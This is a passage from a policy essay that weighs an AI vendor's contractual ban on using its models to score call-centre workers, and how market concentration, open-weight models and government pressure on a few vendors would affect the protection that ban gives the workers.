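The third reply is based on the call-centre agents, who have the most at stake. They voted for neither the ban nor the scoring, and their employer probably never asked them about the scoring. Where local law gives them little protection, a foreign company's clause may be better than nothing, and I expect many of them would welcome it. The vendor can still waive the clause, however, so the protection remains uncertain.

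The first two replies weaken if a few vendors come to dominate the market. Switching vendors doesn't help if the remaining ones have copied one another's terms, and a vendor's refusal to sell starts to look like prohibition when there is nobody else to buy from. Open-weight models with permissive licences are the main safeguard against this, so the case for tolerating vendors' limits depends partly on such models being available.

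Concentration has a mixed effect on the third reply. The ban would cover more workplaces, and an operator could no longer escape it by changing supplier, so more agents would benefit while it lasted. But the ban would also be easier to remove, because a government would have to pressure only two or three companies. The Defense Department has shown what that pressure can look like. The agents' protection would then depend on which government had the most influence over those companies, and it is unlikely to be their own.
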